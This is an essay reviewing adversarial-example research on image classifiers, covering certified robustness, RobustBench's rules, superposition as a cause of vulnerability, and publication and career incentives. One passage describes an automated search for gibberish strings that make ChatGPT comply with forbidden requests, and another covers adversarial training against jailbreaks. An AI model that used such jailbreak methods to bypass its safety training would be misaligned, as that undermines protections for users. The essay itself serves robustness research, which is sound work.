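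The assumption looks safer for colour photographs, where the budgets are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite a demonstration that an l∞ change of 16/255, four times the standard ImageNet budget, can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The claim about measurement therefore holds best where budgets are small, and it would weaken if better defences led researchers to raise them.

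### Proofs in place of attacks

A norm limit describes the set of allowed images exactly, which makes it possible to prove something about all of them at once. In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs described earlier, each weight was 0.01 or −0.01 and a cat picture scored +0.5. With a budget of 4/255, the most that any attacker can take off the score is

3,072 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.48.

The score stays above zero, so the classifier's output is "cat" for every image within the budget. This guarantee is the simplest form of certified robustness, and it doesn't require trying any attacks. At 5/255, the score can fall by as much as 0.60, so the guarantee fails.

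In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that such proofs end the "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new attack breaks the last defence. They also use certification to defend the norms themselves. A norm is a crude measure of how similar two pictures are, but one can calculate with it. If a second neural network judged similarity instead, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

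The calculation is much harder for a deep network than for a linear classifier. Methods that always reach a definite answer, given enough time, have to solve an NP-complete problem. Mangal and colleagues report that leading ones could take five minutes per image on a small network and still settle at most about 80% of the images. Faster methods never certify an image wrongly, but they fail to certify some safe images. Some of them bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. If the top label leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of l2 distance, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer.

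Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, researchers can show statistically that no small change to the original could overturn it. The guarantee holds with a stated probability, usually at least 99.9%. It needs so many copies that researchers typically test the method on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, suit this method because they can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. This is a case of another field helping research on small perturbations, so it isn't evidence that such research helps other fields.

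Mangal and colleagues also worked out what certification guarantees about a model as a whole. One measures the share of test images on which the model is both correct and certified. The model's expected accuracy cannot fall below the true value of that share, however an attacker uses the budget, provided that two conditions hold:

1. Images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart.
2. No change within ε alters an image's true label.

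The certified MNIST model that Tramèr and colleagues tested shows why the second condition matters. On 100 digits that their program had altered within the certified limit of 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, above its guaranteed 87%. But its labels matched those of the human labellers on only 63% of the digits.

The software that carries out a proof can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three exploitable flaws in a certifier that Leino and others had published. Two were programming bugs, one of which miscalculated Lipschitz constants for models with small weights, and the third came from floating-point rounding. Someone could have posted a model online with a false claim of robustness, and the certifier would have confirmed it. To fix this, the paper presents a certifier whose own code is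 proven correct.

A deployed system can run a certifier on every input and refuse to answer, or call a person, when the check fails. This protects against an attacker who stays within the budget. But a certificate for the submitted picture guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same answer. A digit with a line drawn across it may get the wrong label and a valid certificate, because the pictures near it get the wrong label too. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that developers have not widely adopted certified defences.

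### A robust model and a secure system

Carlini and colleagues grant that resisting small changes does not make a model robust to realistic attacks. They argue that the reverse is "almost certainly" true: a model that fails against small changes will also fail against realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness "necessary but not sufficient". The reasoning is that an attacker with more freedom can always choose to use less of it. If T is the set of changes a real attacker can make, and it contains every change within the budget, then

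maximum loss over T ≥ maximum loss over changes within the budget.

The inequality holds only if T contains those changes. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the standard attacker is too strong, because making arbitrary small changes to an image requires complete control over the model's input. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign does not control each pixel that a car's camera records. A network could in principle be vulnerable to fine pixel noise and still read every stickered sign correctly. The defenders' argument works better for an attacker who uploads a file to a website, because they can set every pixel.

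Even when the condition is necessary for a robust model, it may be unnecessary for a secure system. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) illustrates the difference with a version of the test set attack. In the example, a classifier has a 2% error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs about 50 tries on average to find an image the classifier gets wrong, then resubmits it for all the remaining tries, so the classifier gets 99.51% of the submissions wrong. Adversarial training does not help, because it generally does not lower the error rate on unaltered images. To limit the attacker to a 5% success rate, the classifier would need to lower that error rate to roughly 1 in 10,000.

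Goodfellow's alternative leaves the classifier unchanged. The system stores every input and declines to answer repeats. The attacker can then cause errors on no more than about 2% of submissions, even though the model is no more robust. Goodfellow offered this as an illustration and listed its weaknesses. An attacker could add a little noise to each repeat, or use a private copy of the model to collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. Honest users also send duplicates, as when two people receive the same email and both check it for spam. A practical system would need other measures, such as limits on how many queries each user can make.

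The usefulness of the standard score also depends on the rest of the system. In another of Goodfellow's examples, a guard photographs each visitor to a secure building, and an intruder wears glasses designed to fool the face recognition. If every failed attempt risks arrest, the intruder cannot experiment at the door. The share of people who could get in with the right glasses is then a useful measure, because intruders are less likely to try when their chance of success is low. The measure is much less useful if the intruder can buy a copy of the software and search beforehand for a combination of face and glasses that works.

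Mangal and colleagues write that the effect of a model's robustness on the wider system is relatively unexplored. Their evidence that robustness improves safety is indirect. Researchers have found that they can prove stronger safety properties for machines that rely on cameras when the vision models are more accurate. Models trained for robustness also tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust. But it doesn't follow that making a model more robust makes it more accurate overall. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially was less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one.

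Some also doubt that anyone needs to work on this necessary condition. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes the argument that a superintelligent system would not be fooled by small pixel changes, so the problem will disappear as models improve. Mangal and colleagues counter that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images on which models train, so more natural data won't necessarily remove them, and that the largest models of 2023 were still vulnerable after standard training. *Safetywashing* finds verbal arguments on both sides unhelpful and instead compares benchmark scores with models' general capability. The results differed between older robustness tests and tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a language model's safety training. Some of the benchmarks seemed to measure something other than capability, which is a reason to study robustness separately but doesn't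 show that small pixel changes are the right thing to study.

### What carries over to other problems

Goodfellow originally hoped that a solution to the toy problem would generalise. A robust network might resist attacks it was not trained for, or a training method might be useful in another setting even if the networks themselves are not. Most of the evidence is against the first possibility.

Defences often fail when the norm or the size limit changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and Chen that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained for l∞ changes, could be fooled by small changes measured in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues note that training at a limit of 0.3 gives very little protection at 0.4. To address the first problem, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained models on l∞, l2 and l1 attacks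 at once (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). Their MNIST models reached only 50% robust accuracy, well short of what a model can achieve against one kind of attack alone.

Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, in which a network learns to make its gradients uninformative, so the attack used in training fails to find its errors. But Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple statistical setting there must be some trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation, including between norm-bounded changes and spatial ones such as rotations. If the same holds for real images, protecting against one kind of change can reduce protection against another, and researchers cannot assume that better l∞ robustness means better robustness in general.

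Robust training can also make a network insensitive to changes that should alter its output. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether its brightness is below or above 0.5. Most small l∞ changes then have no effect, since a pixel at 0.1 stays black until its brightness rises by 0.4. But the classifier gains this robustness by discarding information, so a picture that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after this step and must then get the same label.

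Trained networks showed the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues took the altered digits that people read as a different digit and compared each network's answers with the new human labels. On the digits altered within an l∞ limit of 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new labels 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes within that limit never matched them. On the digits altered under the l0 norm, the ordinary network matched the new labels 80% of the time, and a network designed to resist l0 changes matched them only 38% of the time.

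Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the training data let networks learn shortcuts that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and a network can rely on it even under large perturbations, although it is a poor guide to what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made such shortcuts less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgement, though networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

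These experiments are strong evidence against using robust accuracy on MNIST as a measure of general robustness, but weaker evidence about photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations, and they expected the same trade-off on other collections once such training became possible there. Their program altered only 100 digits under each limit, and the comparison included only the altered digits that had changed people's answers.

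The evidence in favour is mainly about methods. Mangal and colleagues note that a rotated photograph is far from the original in any lp norm, but the angle of rotation is a single number, so researchers can limit it and reuse the attacks, training and proofs from lp research. They also cite work in which better lp robustness improved robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues list uses for robust models beyond security, including learning new tasks from less data, producing understandable explanations, and stabilising the training of image generators. When they analysed the models in their own collection, the results were mixed. The robust models were markedly underconfident, which made their stated probabilities less reliable, and some leaked more private information about their training data than ordinary models did.

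Language models are a harder test, because no small change to a word corresponds to brightening a pixel by 8/255. The idea of using optimisation to search for a damaging input still carried over. Mangal and colleagues describe an attack in which an automated search finds a string of gibberish that leads ChatGPT to comply with a forbidden request when added to it. They note that such strings are not easily described by a norm limit.

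Inside the model, however, each word becomes a list of numbers, so a norm limit makes sense again. Adversarial training can therefore apply the 2017 method to these internal representations instead of pixels, perturbing them within a limit while teaching the model to keep refusing harmful requests. This avoids a slow search through possible sentences. But the limit has no obvious connection with what an attacker can type. Some changes within it may correspond to no text, and a successful jailbreak may change the representations by much more. Researchers still have to test the model against actual jailbreaks before they can say it is safer, just as they have to test an image network trained at 8/255 against stickers and rotations.

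Goodfellow's slides suggest another link to AI safety. A system that gradually adjusts an input to increase its reward, by following gradients, stays close to its starting point for the first few steps. The norm limit describes those steps fairly well, and Goodfellow asks what happens after more steps or with a different search method. The toy problem may reasonably model the start of such a process, but the later steps matter at least as much to anyone worried about the outcome.

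### What the errors show about networks

The remaining claim is that people and machines recognise images in fundamentally different ways, and it does not depend on there being an attacker or on solutions generalising. Carlini and colleagues draw this conclusion because networks can match or beat people at recognising images, yet drop to the level of random guessing after a change that people hardly notice. Mangal and colleagues compare this to a model that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. The model has learned an association that held in its training images but has nothing to do with being a dog. When an adversarial perturbation that means nothing to a person changes the network's answer, it suggests that the network relies on cues of this kind.

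An experiment from 2019 suggested that the cues are more useful than a tennis ball. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reported it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In outline it went as follows:

1. Take an ordinary network and a set of correctly labelled training images.
2. Choose a wrong label for each image, such as "dog" for a cat.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network gives it the wrong label. To a person it still shows a cat.
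4. Store the altered image with the label "dog", so that to a person the new training set looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on this set alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

As Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise the result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training the new network on these images produced correct behaviour on clean ones. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added. Those patterns must therefore have carried real information about dogs, rather than being meaningless noise that happened to exploit a flaw in the first network.

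Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features. They help to predict the label, but people do not see them, and a small change can reverse them. On this account, training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using these patterns, and adversarial examples result from how well it has learned the data. The account also explains two earlier findings. Networks trained separately on similar data would learn many of the same patterns, so an attack on one would often work on another. A network trained to ignore the patterns would lose some accuracy because it would be discarding useful information.

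Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. In their account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction among its internal activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, however, the layer can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one active feature makes others that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

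On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small and the network learns to suppress it. An attacker can activate many features at once so that their interference adds up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each contributes only 0.01 to the target, but together they contribute 0.5. This resembles the linear classifier, where thousands of tiny pixel changes all pushed the output in the same direction. In a deep network the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

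Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on toy models that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. In such models, researchers can measure superposition exactly and increase it by making the features rarer. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models in which each feature was present in 10% to 100% of inputs, and attacked them with l2 changes of 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip at the point where features settled into opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they trained the toy models adversarially. This reduced superposition, and in one comparison the features in the non-robust model interfered with each other about twice as much as those in the robust one.

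Making features rarer also changes the models' test data, which complicates the first result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made models with more superposition look less vulnerable, so it would not explain the trend. The second experiment is a useful check because it compares models trained on equally rare features.

They next studied ResNet18, a standard image network, using versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist l2 changes of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. In the last block of layers, an average of 126 features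 were active for a clean image, compared with 351 under projected gradient descent and only 128 under the weaker one-step attack.

The evidence from toy models is fairly strong because the experimenters could change either superposition or robustness and see how the other changed. The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker because reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis's case for this proxy rests partly on not having thought of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but such networks might, for example, produce smoother activations for some unrelated reason. Gorton and Lewis also accept that superposition may be one cause among several.

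The 2019 experiment is consistent with both explanations. Gorton and Lewis can account for it because, if an attack works by activating combinations of features that the network uses for real images, a new network trained on the altered images will learn something about those features. The explanations may also be compatible with each other, with one describing which patterns a network learns from the data and the other how it packs them together.

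Theoretical work continued in 2026 on the related question of why networks that look robust on their training data often fail on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance. If such a function has an average squared error of R on its training data, its average worst-case error within a distance ρ of those points is at most (√R + Lρ)². With R = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that bound is 0.01. If label noise makes an average error of at least 0.04 unavoidable on new data, the function's error there will be at least 0.03 higher than its average worst-case error around the training points. The norm limit is a mathematical tool here, and the result would be just as interesting if no one ever attacked a classifier. The result does not bear on whether superposition is the cause.

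A more direct test would be to reduce superposition in a real network by some means other than adversarial training and see whether the network becomes harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. If they are right about the cause, making a network more robust unavoidably reduces the number of features it can store, because it requires reducing superposition. It would also mean that research on making networks robust and research on making them understandable partly address the same problem.

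## The explanation from benchmarks, publication incentives and PhD timelines

A researcher can accept that real attackers ignore the limit on perturbation size and still write another paper on defending against small changes. The reason might be that the problem is interesting in its own right, as its defenders hold, or that such a paper is the surest way to publish before a scholarship runs out. According to the incentive explanation, career reasons like the second did more to keep researchers on the problem than any belief about its relevance. If so, better arguments from the critics would have led few researchers to switch topics, and many more would have switched if conferences had changed what they accept or students had been given a different amount of time to finish.

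*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, gives a short version of this explanation. The post's author wondered why researchers had put so much work into such doubtful gains, and suggested that the work was fun and easy. One short equation defines the problem, and training the models requires no domain knowledge. The author presented this as speculation. A stronger case has to show how the rewards worked and whether scientists respond to such rewards.

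### RobustBench's rules

When Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020, they made results comparable by fixing almost everything that a researcher might otherwise choose:

- The images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures, but in 100 classes) or ImageNet.
- The budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has the same limits as CIFAR-10.
- The standard test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning.
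- The model must be of a kind that AutoAttack can test reliably.

The first two attacks in the suite are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and each tries to increase a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, and the fourth uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and the four attacks then succeed on 300, 40, 5 and 1 of them. That leaves 554 images classified correctly, so the model's robust accuracy is 55.4%.

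The last rule excludes three kinds of defence. Some networks have gradients of zero with respect to the input, for example because they round the pixel values first, so an attack can't use the gradients to work out how to change the image. Others classify images partly at random, which disrupts attacks and can give the same image different answers on different runs. A third group solves an optimisation problem every time it classifies an image, and computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues argued that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that a fair test would need an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. They acknowledged that excluding them could bias the ranking, and said they would relax the rule if a reliable standard test appeared.

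These rules settle most of a paper's experiments in advance. A researcher with an idea for a better training method knows which images to use, how large a perturbation to allow, which attack to run and which earlier results to beat. Two lines of code measure accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy. The project's library supplied more than 80 earlier models, so researchers did not have to rebuild them for comparison. A reviewer can check that the paper followed the standard settings and that robust accuracy improved. Without a shared test, reviewers had to judge whether researchers had attacked their own defences hard enough, and reviewers often got that wrong.

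This practice is common across machine learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, trace it to government funders who, after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, wanted to know what their grants had achieved. A single agreed measure lets researchers compare contributions quickly and rely less on slower methods such as peer review and theory. Koch and colleagues also describe good benchmark results as scientific capital that researchers seek and others use to rank them. A researcher who doubts that a benchmark measures anything useful can still earn that capital by doing well on it.

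A benchmark also affects what kind of solution people look for. RobustBench accepts only classifiers that turn one image into one set of scores. This excludes Goodfellow's example of a system that stores every input and refuses repeats, as well as a phone that checks the depth of a face in addition to its image. Such systems may be much harder to attack, but their builders cannot cite a RobustBench ranking for them.

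RobustBench appeared two years after the critics' paper, so it cannot explain why people kept working on the problem between 2018 and 2020. But an informal benchmark already existed. Croce and colleagues report that researchers commonly tested new l∞ attacks on the same two sets of public models, one of them from Mądry and colleagues. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as RobustBench's most commonly reported task, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. A popular benchmark also gives researchers a subject for more papers, such as *VanillaBench*, which adds the ordinary, undefended models that RobustBench lacks.

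### Getting a paper past reviewers

To work on small perturbations, a student needs a public collection of images, a network and enough computing power to train it. The student does not need permission from a company to access anything, or knowledge of how a content filter processes uploads or what a malicious program needs to keep running.

Proposing a different threat model takes more work than using the standard one. Researchers must describe an attacker, argue that this attacker exists or could exist, and collect suitable data. They must also write new attacks and rerun earlier defences under the new rules, because no published numbers exist for comparison. If the attacker may change an image in any way that preserves its content, people may have to check the altered images. A reviewer can object to any of these steps. A paper that uses a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 avoids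 most of these objections because hundreds of earlier papers made the same choices.

Researchers once had to justify the standard problem to reviewers too. *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022) describes how Euro S&P, a European security conference, rejected Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper. One reviewer said it was not a security paper and belonged at a machine learning venue. A complaint in the final reviews was that it lacked a clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning. The paper later became one of the most cited in the history of computer security conferences, and Carlini thinks it helped make lp distances standard. Later researchers could cite papers like this one as motivation, but those who propose a new threat model have to justify it themselves, roughly as Carlini and Wagner did in 2016.

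Reviewers' assessments also depend on how easily they can check a claim. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Carlini said it would take two days to tell whether a defence against adversarial examples works, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a defence of a language model. The goal for image classifiers is simply to give the altered image its original label, but no comparable formula exists for "never explain how to build a bomb". Defences against small perturbations can at least be tested, although few reviewers have Carlini's skill or two days to spare.

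*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy, after removing duplicates. At security venues, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90. AI venues were closer to balance, at 332 to 297, and the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had somewhat more defence papers than attack papers. Zhang's explanation is that an attack needs to succeed only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks on many models without making the system much less useful.

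A fixed benchmark makes the defender's task more manageable because the requirement, such as surviving AutoAttack at 8/255, is demanding but finite. This may help defence papers get accepted at machine learning conferences. Zhang's counts are weak evidence for this. They cover many other subjects, such as privacy attacks and model theft, and include only published work that the reviews cited, so they don't show how likely an attack or defence submission is to be accepted. Computer vision conferences also had the opposite pattern. CVPR, the best known of them, had more than four attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang attributes this to the influence of adversarial examples, where attacks became a central way to expose weaknesses and many defences struggled to gain lasting credibility.

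Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't dislike novelty as such. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites research in which journal reviewers and editors favoured novel manuscripts, while grant panels marked novel proposals down. Conference reviewers may behave like the journal reviewers. But a new training method for a familiar problem is also novel, and it doesn't require reviewers to accept a new account of what the problem is. The explanation from publication incentives requires only that reviewers prefer this safer kind of novelty, and none of these findings directly measures whether they do.

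### What a lost year costs a PhD student

A deadline can keep a student working on one problem even when another would be more productive. In an invented example, a student who stays on small perturbations publishes 2 papers a year. A student who switches publishes nothing for a year while learning the new area, and then 2.5 papers a year.

| Years since the decision | Total papers if the student stays | Total papers if the student switches |
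|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.5 |

A student who switches areas needs five years to catch up in number of papers. If the student reads the critics' paper at the start of the third year of a five-year PhD, only three years remain, and switching means graduating and applying for jobs with one paper fewer. This is true even if the student fully agrees with the critics and knows that the new area is more productive in the long run.

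In general, if switching costs d years without papers, and the rates before and after are a and b papers a year, the break-even time is

d × b / (b − a).

The break-even time depends heavily on the inputs. If the student loses only six months, it falls to 2.5 years. If the new area yields 3 papers a year instead of 2.5, it falls to 3 years. If the new area is no more productive than the old one, the student never catches up. The formula counts all papers equally, so it doesn't account for a student's willingness to give up one paper to work on something more useful.

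A supervisor with a permanent job can look further ahead. Over ten years, on the same figures, a researcher who stays would publish 20 papers and one who switches would publish 22.5. But much of a supervisor's research depends on students, who have less time, and a supervisor who cares about their prospects has a reason to give them a problem they can publish on soon.

The example explains why someone already working on small perturbations would stay, but a new student has no such work to abandon and must spend time learning either problem. A student who was halfway through a PhD in 2018 would normally have finished long before 2026. For PhD timelines to explain the later papers, the old problem must also have been quicker to start on. This is plausible when the supervisor knows the problem well, the laboratory has working code and a public benchmark supplies the comparisons. If a beginner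 needs three months to produce results on the old problem and a year on a new one, the extra nine months discourage the student from choosing the new one, as the lost time does in the example.

The closest data on students concern people who changed discipline before starting a PhD. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. They used the text of research abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were, and compared applicants with similar grades and backgrounds who applied to the same programme in the same year. A change of average size was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points against an overall rate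 of 15%. Among students who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. Students who had changed subject published about as much as other students and received about as many citations.

These results support the claim that changing direction causes delays, with no sign of a later gain in papers or citations. But moving from physics to sociology is a much bigger change than moving from small perturbations to malware detection. The delay from changing topic within machine learning could be far shorter, and the study cannot show whether fear of a delay deters students who have already started.

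### How scientists choose problems

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; journal version 2015) measured how often scientists take risks in choosing problems, using about 6.5 million abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry. It treated two chemicals as linked once both had appeared in the same article. Each later article could repeat known links, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a chemical that was new to the literature. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in published articles were repeats.

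The proportions hardly changed over the period, even as opportunities grew. In 1983 there were 22 times as many untested links between known chemicals as tested ones, and by 2008 there were 188 times as many. Many of the untested links were surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were not taking full advantage of the new possibilities and were concentrating more on what they already knew.

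They then asked whether the caution was rational. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. A scientist who wants only to maximise expected citations should choose a new link if

(chance of success) × 11.00 > (chance of success with a repeat project) × 8.38.

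If a repeat project succeeds 80% of the time, the riskier project must succeed at least 61% of the time to match it, and a project with a new chemical at least 52%. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects probably succeed less often than this, which would make repetition the better choice for someone who needs citations. They could not check this because failed projects don't produce articles.

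The study also found more risk-taking than citations alone would justify. Scientists who had won prizes were more likely to introduce new chemicals and links, so Foster and colleagues suggested that some scientists take risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. If the same is true in robustness research, ordinary career incentives would make most people cautious, but a few would still try something different. The analogy is loose, since a new defence against small perturbations can be inventive even though the problem is old.

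Koch and colleagues examined which datasets machine learning researchers used in 26,691 papers, grouped into 133 tasks such as image generation and face recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median score was 0.60, the same as for a task whose five datasets account for 60%, 18%, 9%, 8% and 5% of the uses. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

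Researchers had plenty of alternatives to the established datasets. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made specifically for that task, but researchers used these new datasets less than the established ones. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. This is consistent with researchers choosing benchmarks because they are already recognised. But Koch and colleagues note that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to test a benchmark thoroughly before trusting it. They also counted datasets rather than threat models. A researcher could use CIFAR-10 to study rotations, so heavy use of CIFAR-10 does not by itself show that researchers kept to norm-limited perturbations.

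The rise of deep learning after 2012 is the closest parallel to a change of problem in machine learning. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the decade before that rise. For each year, they used a language model trained on scientific papers to score how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. They then related changes in this score to changes in the same person's output and citations, adjusting for the year, previous performance and co-authors.

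After 2012, a score 10 points higher, which means staying closer to earlier work, was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences. It was also associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. The citation penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew afterwards. A student who had to find a job in 2015 would therefore have seen the extra papers but almost none of the citation penalty. Most people in the study were more senior, so applying the result to students is a guess.

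Prolific researchers changed direction less than others. Bao and colleagues point out that this could be rational, because people with the most output have the most to lose. They also considered whether the people who moved furthest had skills that suited deep learning, in which case others might have gained less from the same move. They could not separate these explanations. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, those who had stayed closer to their earlier work published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was small and could have been due to chance.

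Hill and colleagues (2025) studied moves between research communities more broadly. According to Xiang and colleagues' summary, people who moved had less success in publishing and received fewer citations, partly because their expertise, reputation and contacts belonged to their old community. Xiang and colleagues also cite work in which scientists avoided large moves even when substantial grants were available for a new topic. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, praised Hill and colleagues' data but raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The evaluator also wanted more attention to the benefits of moving (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early and late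 papers and found that those who had changed direction more also tended to gain more in impact. The penalty may therefore depend on how moves are measured and who chooses to move.

### What robustness researchers report

Carlini's recollections fit parts of the incentive explanation. Carlini and Wagner wrote the 2016 paper midway through Carlini's PhD, after Carlini had spent the first half learning to write attack papers. Carlini calls the timing lucky because researchers knew enough about adversarial examples to avoid confusion but little enough that there were "lots of easy ideas to write down". Carlini and Wagner had to explain many of their choices carefully, such as how to scale pixel values. Many of these choices later became standard, which made the next papers easier to write. Carlini regrets not doing more to encourage work on other ways of measuring distance, and wrote in 2022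 that researchers still had not done this work very well.

Carlini's success led people to expect important work, and Carlini stopped writing papers that seemed unimportant. Having one very successful paper also made it easier to take risks. This is a single, exceptional career, but it suggests that reputation can make it easier for researchers to change direction, as well as harder.

The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the lack of progress in robustness largely to a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers, with too little attention to rigorous evaluation. This supports the claim that researchers chased scores. But the paper criticizes poor testing and proposes working on a simpler and more measurable problem, which defenders of small perturbations say they already have.

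The causal evidence for the incentive explanation is therefore indirect. The studies of science show that caution is common and that changing direction can put researchers at a disadvantage, but none of them examines how robustness researchers choose between small perturbations and another threat model. Better evidence would come from a change in incentives that affected only some researchers. For example, if a funder extended some PhD scholarships by a year, one could compare how many students in each group moved to a new problem. One could also survey researchers about what they would work on if publication were guaranteed, though they may not know or admit how much their career affects their choices.

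### Other reasons for staying

The simplest alternative is that researchers stayed because they believed in the problem. Goodfellow had proposed it as a toy problem whose solution might generalise, and failure to solve it quickly is a reason to keep working as well as to give up. Carlini told the alignment researchers that nobody will attack a system by making a cat look like guacamole, but that such errors point to something fundamental about machine learning. The LessWrong forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* adds that the "adversary" need not be a person. If a company tests thousands of inputs and keeps those that attract the most clicks, it can select inputs that exploit a model's mistakes without anyone intending to.

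Belief and incentives are hard to separate because they usually lead researchers to the same choice. People who find a problem interesting are more likely to take it up, and those who have published on it for years have reasons to keep finding it interesting. But if incentives mattered most, researchers with secure jobs, who no longer needed publications, should have left the problem sooner than students who shared their views. In 2022, when the success of the earlier paper had made risks easier to take, Carlini still called norm-limited attacks interesting but was also urging others to work on practical systems.

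The overall growth of machine learning could also explain a large number of papers, even if nothing kept individual researchers on the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 40,000 while the share on small perturbations falls from 2% to 1%. The number of papers on the problem doubles from 200 to 400, even though the average researcher is half as likely to work on it. A rising count is therefore little evidence of whether researchers are moving toward or away from the problem unless we also know the share. Growth would not explain why newcomers chose this problem in particular.

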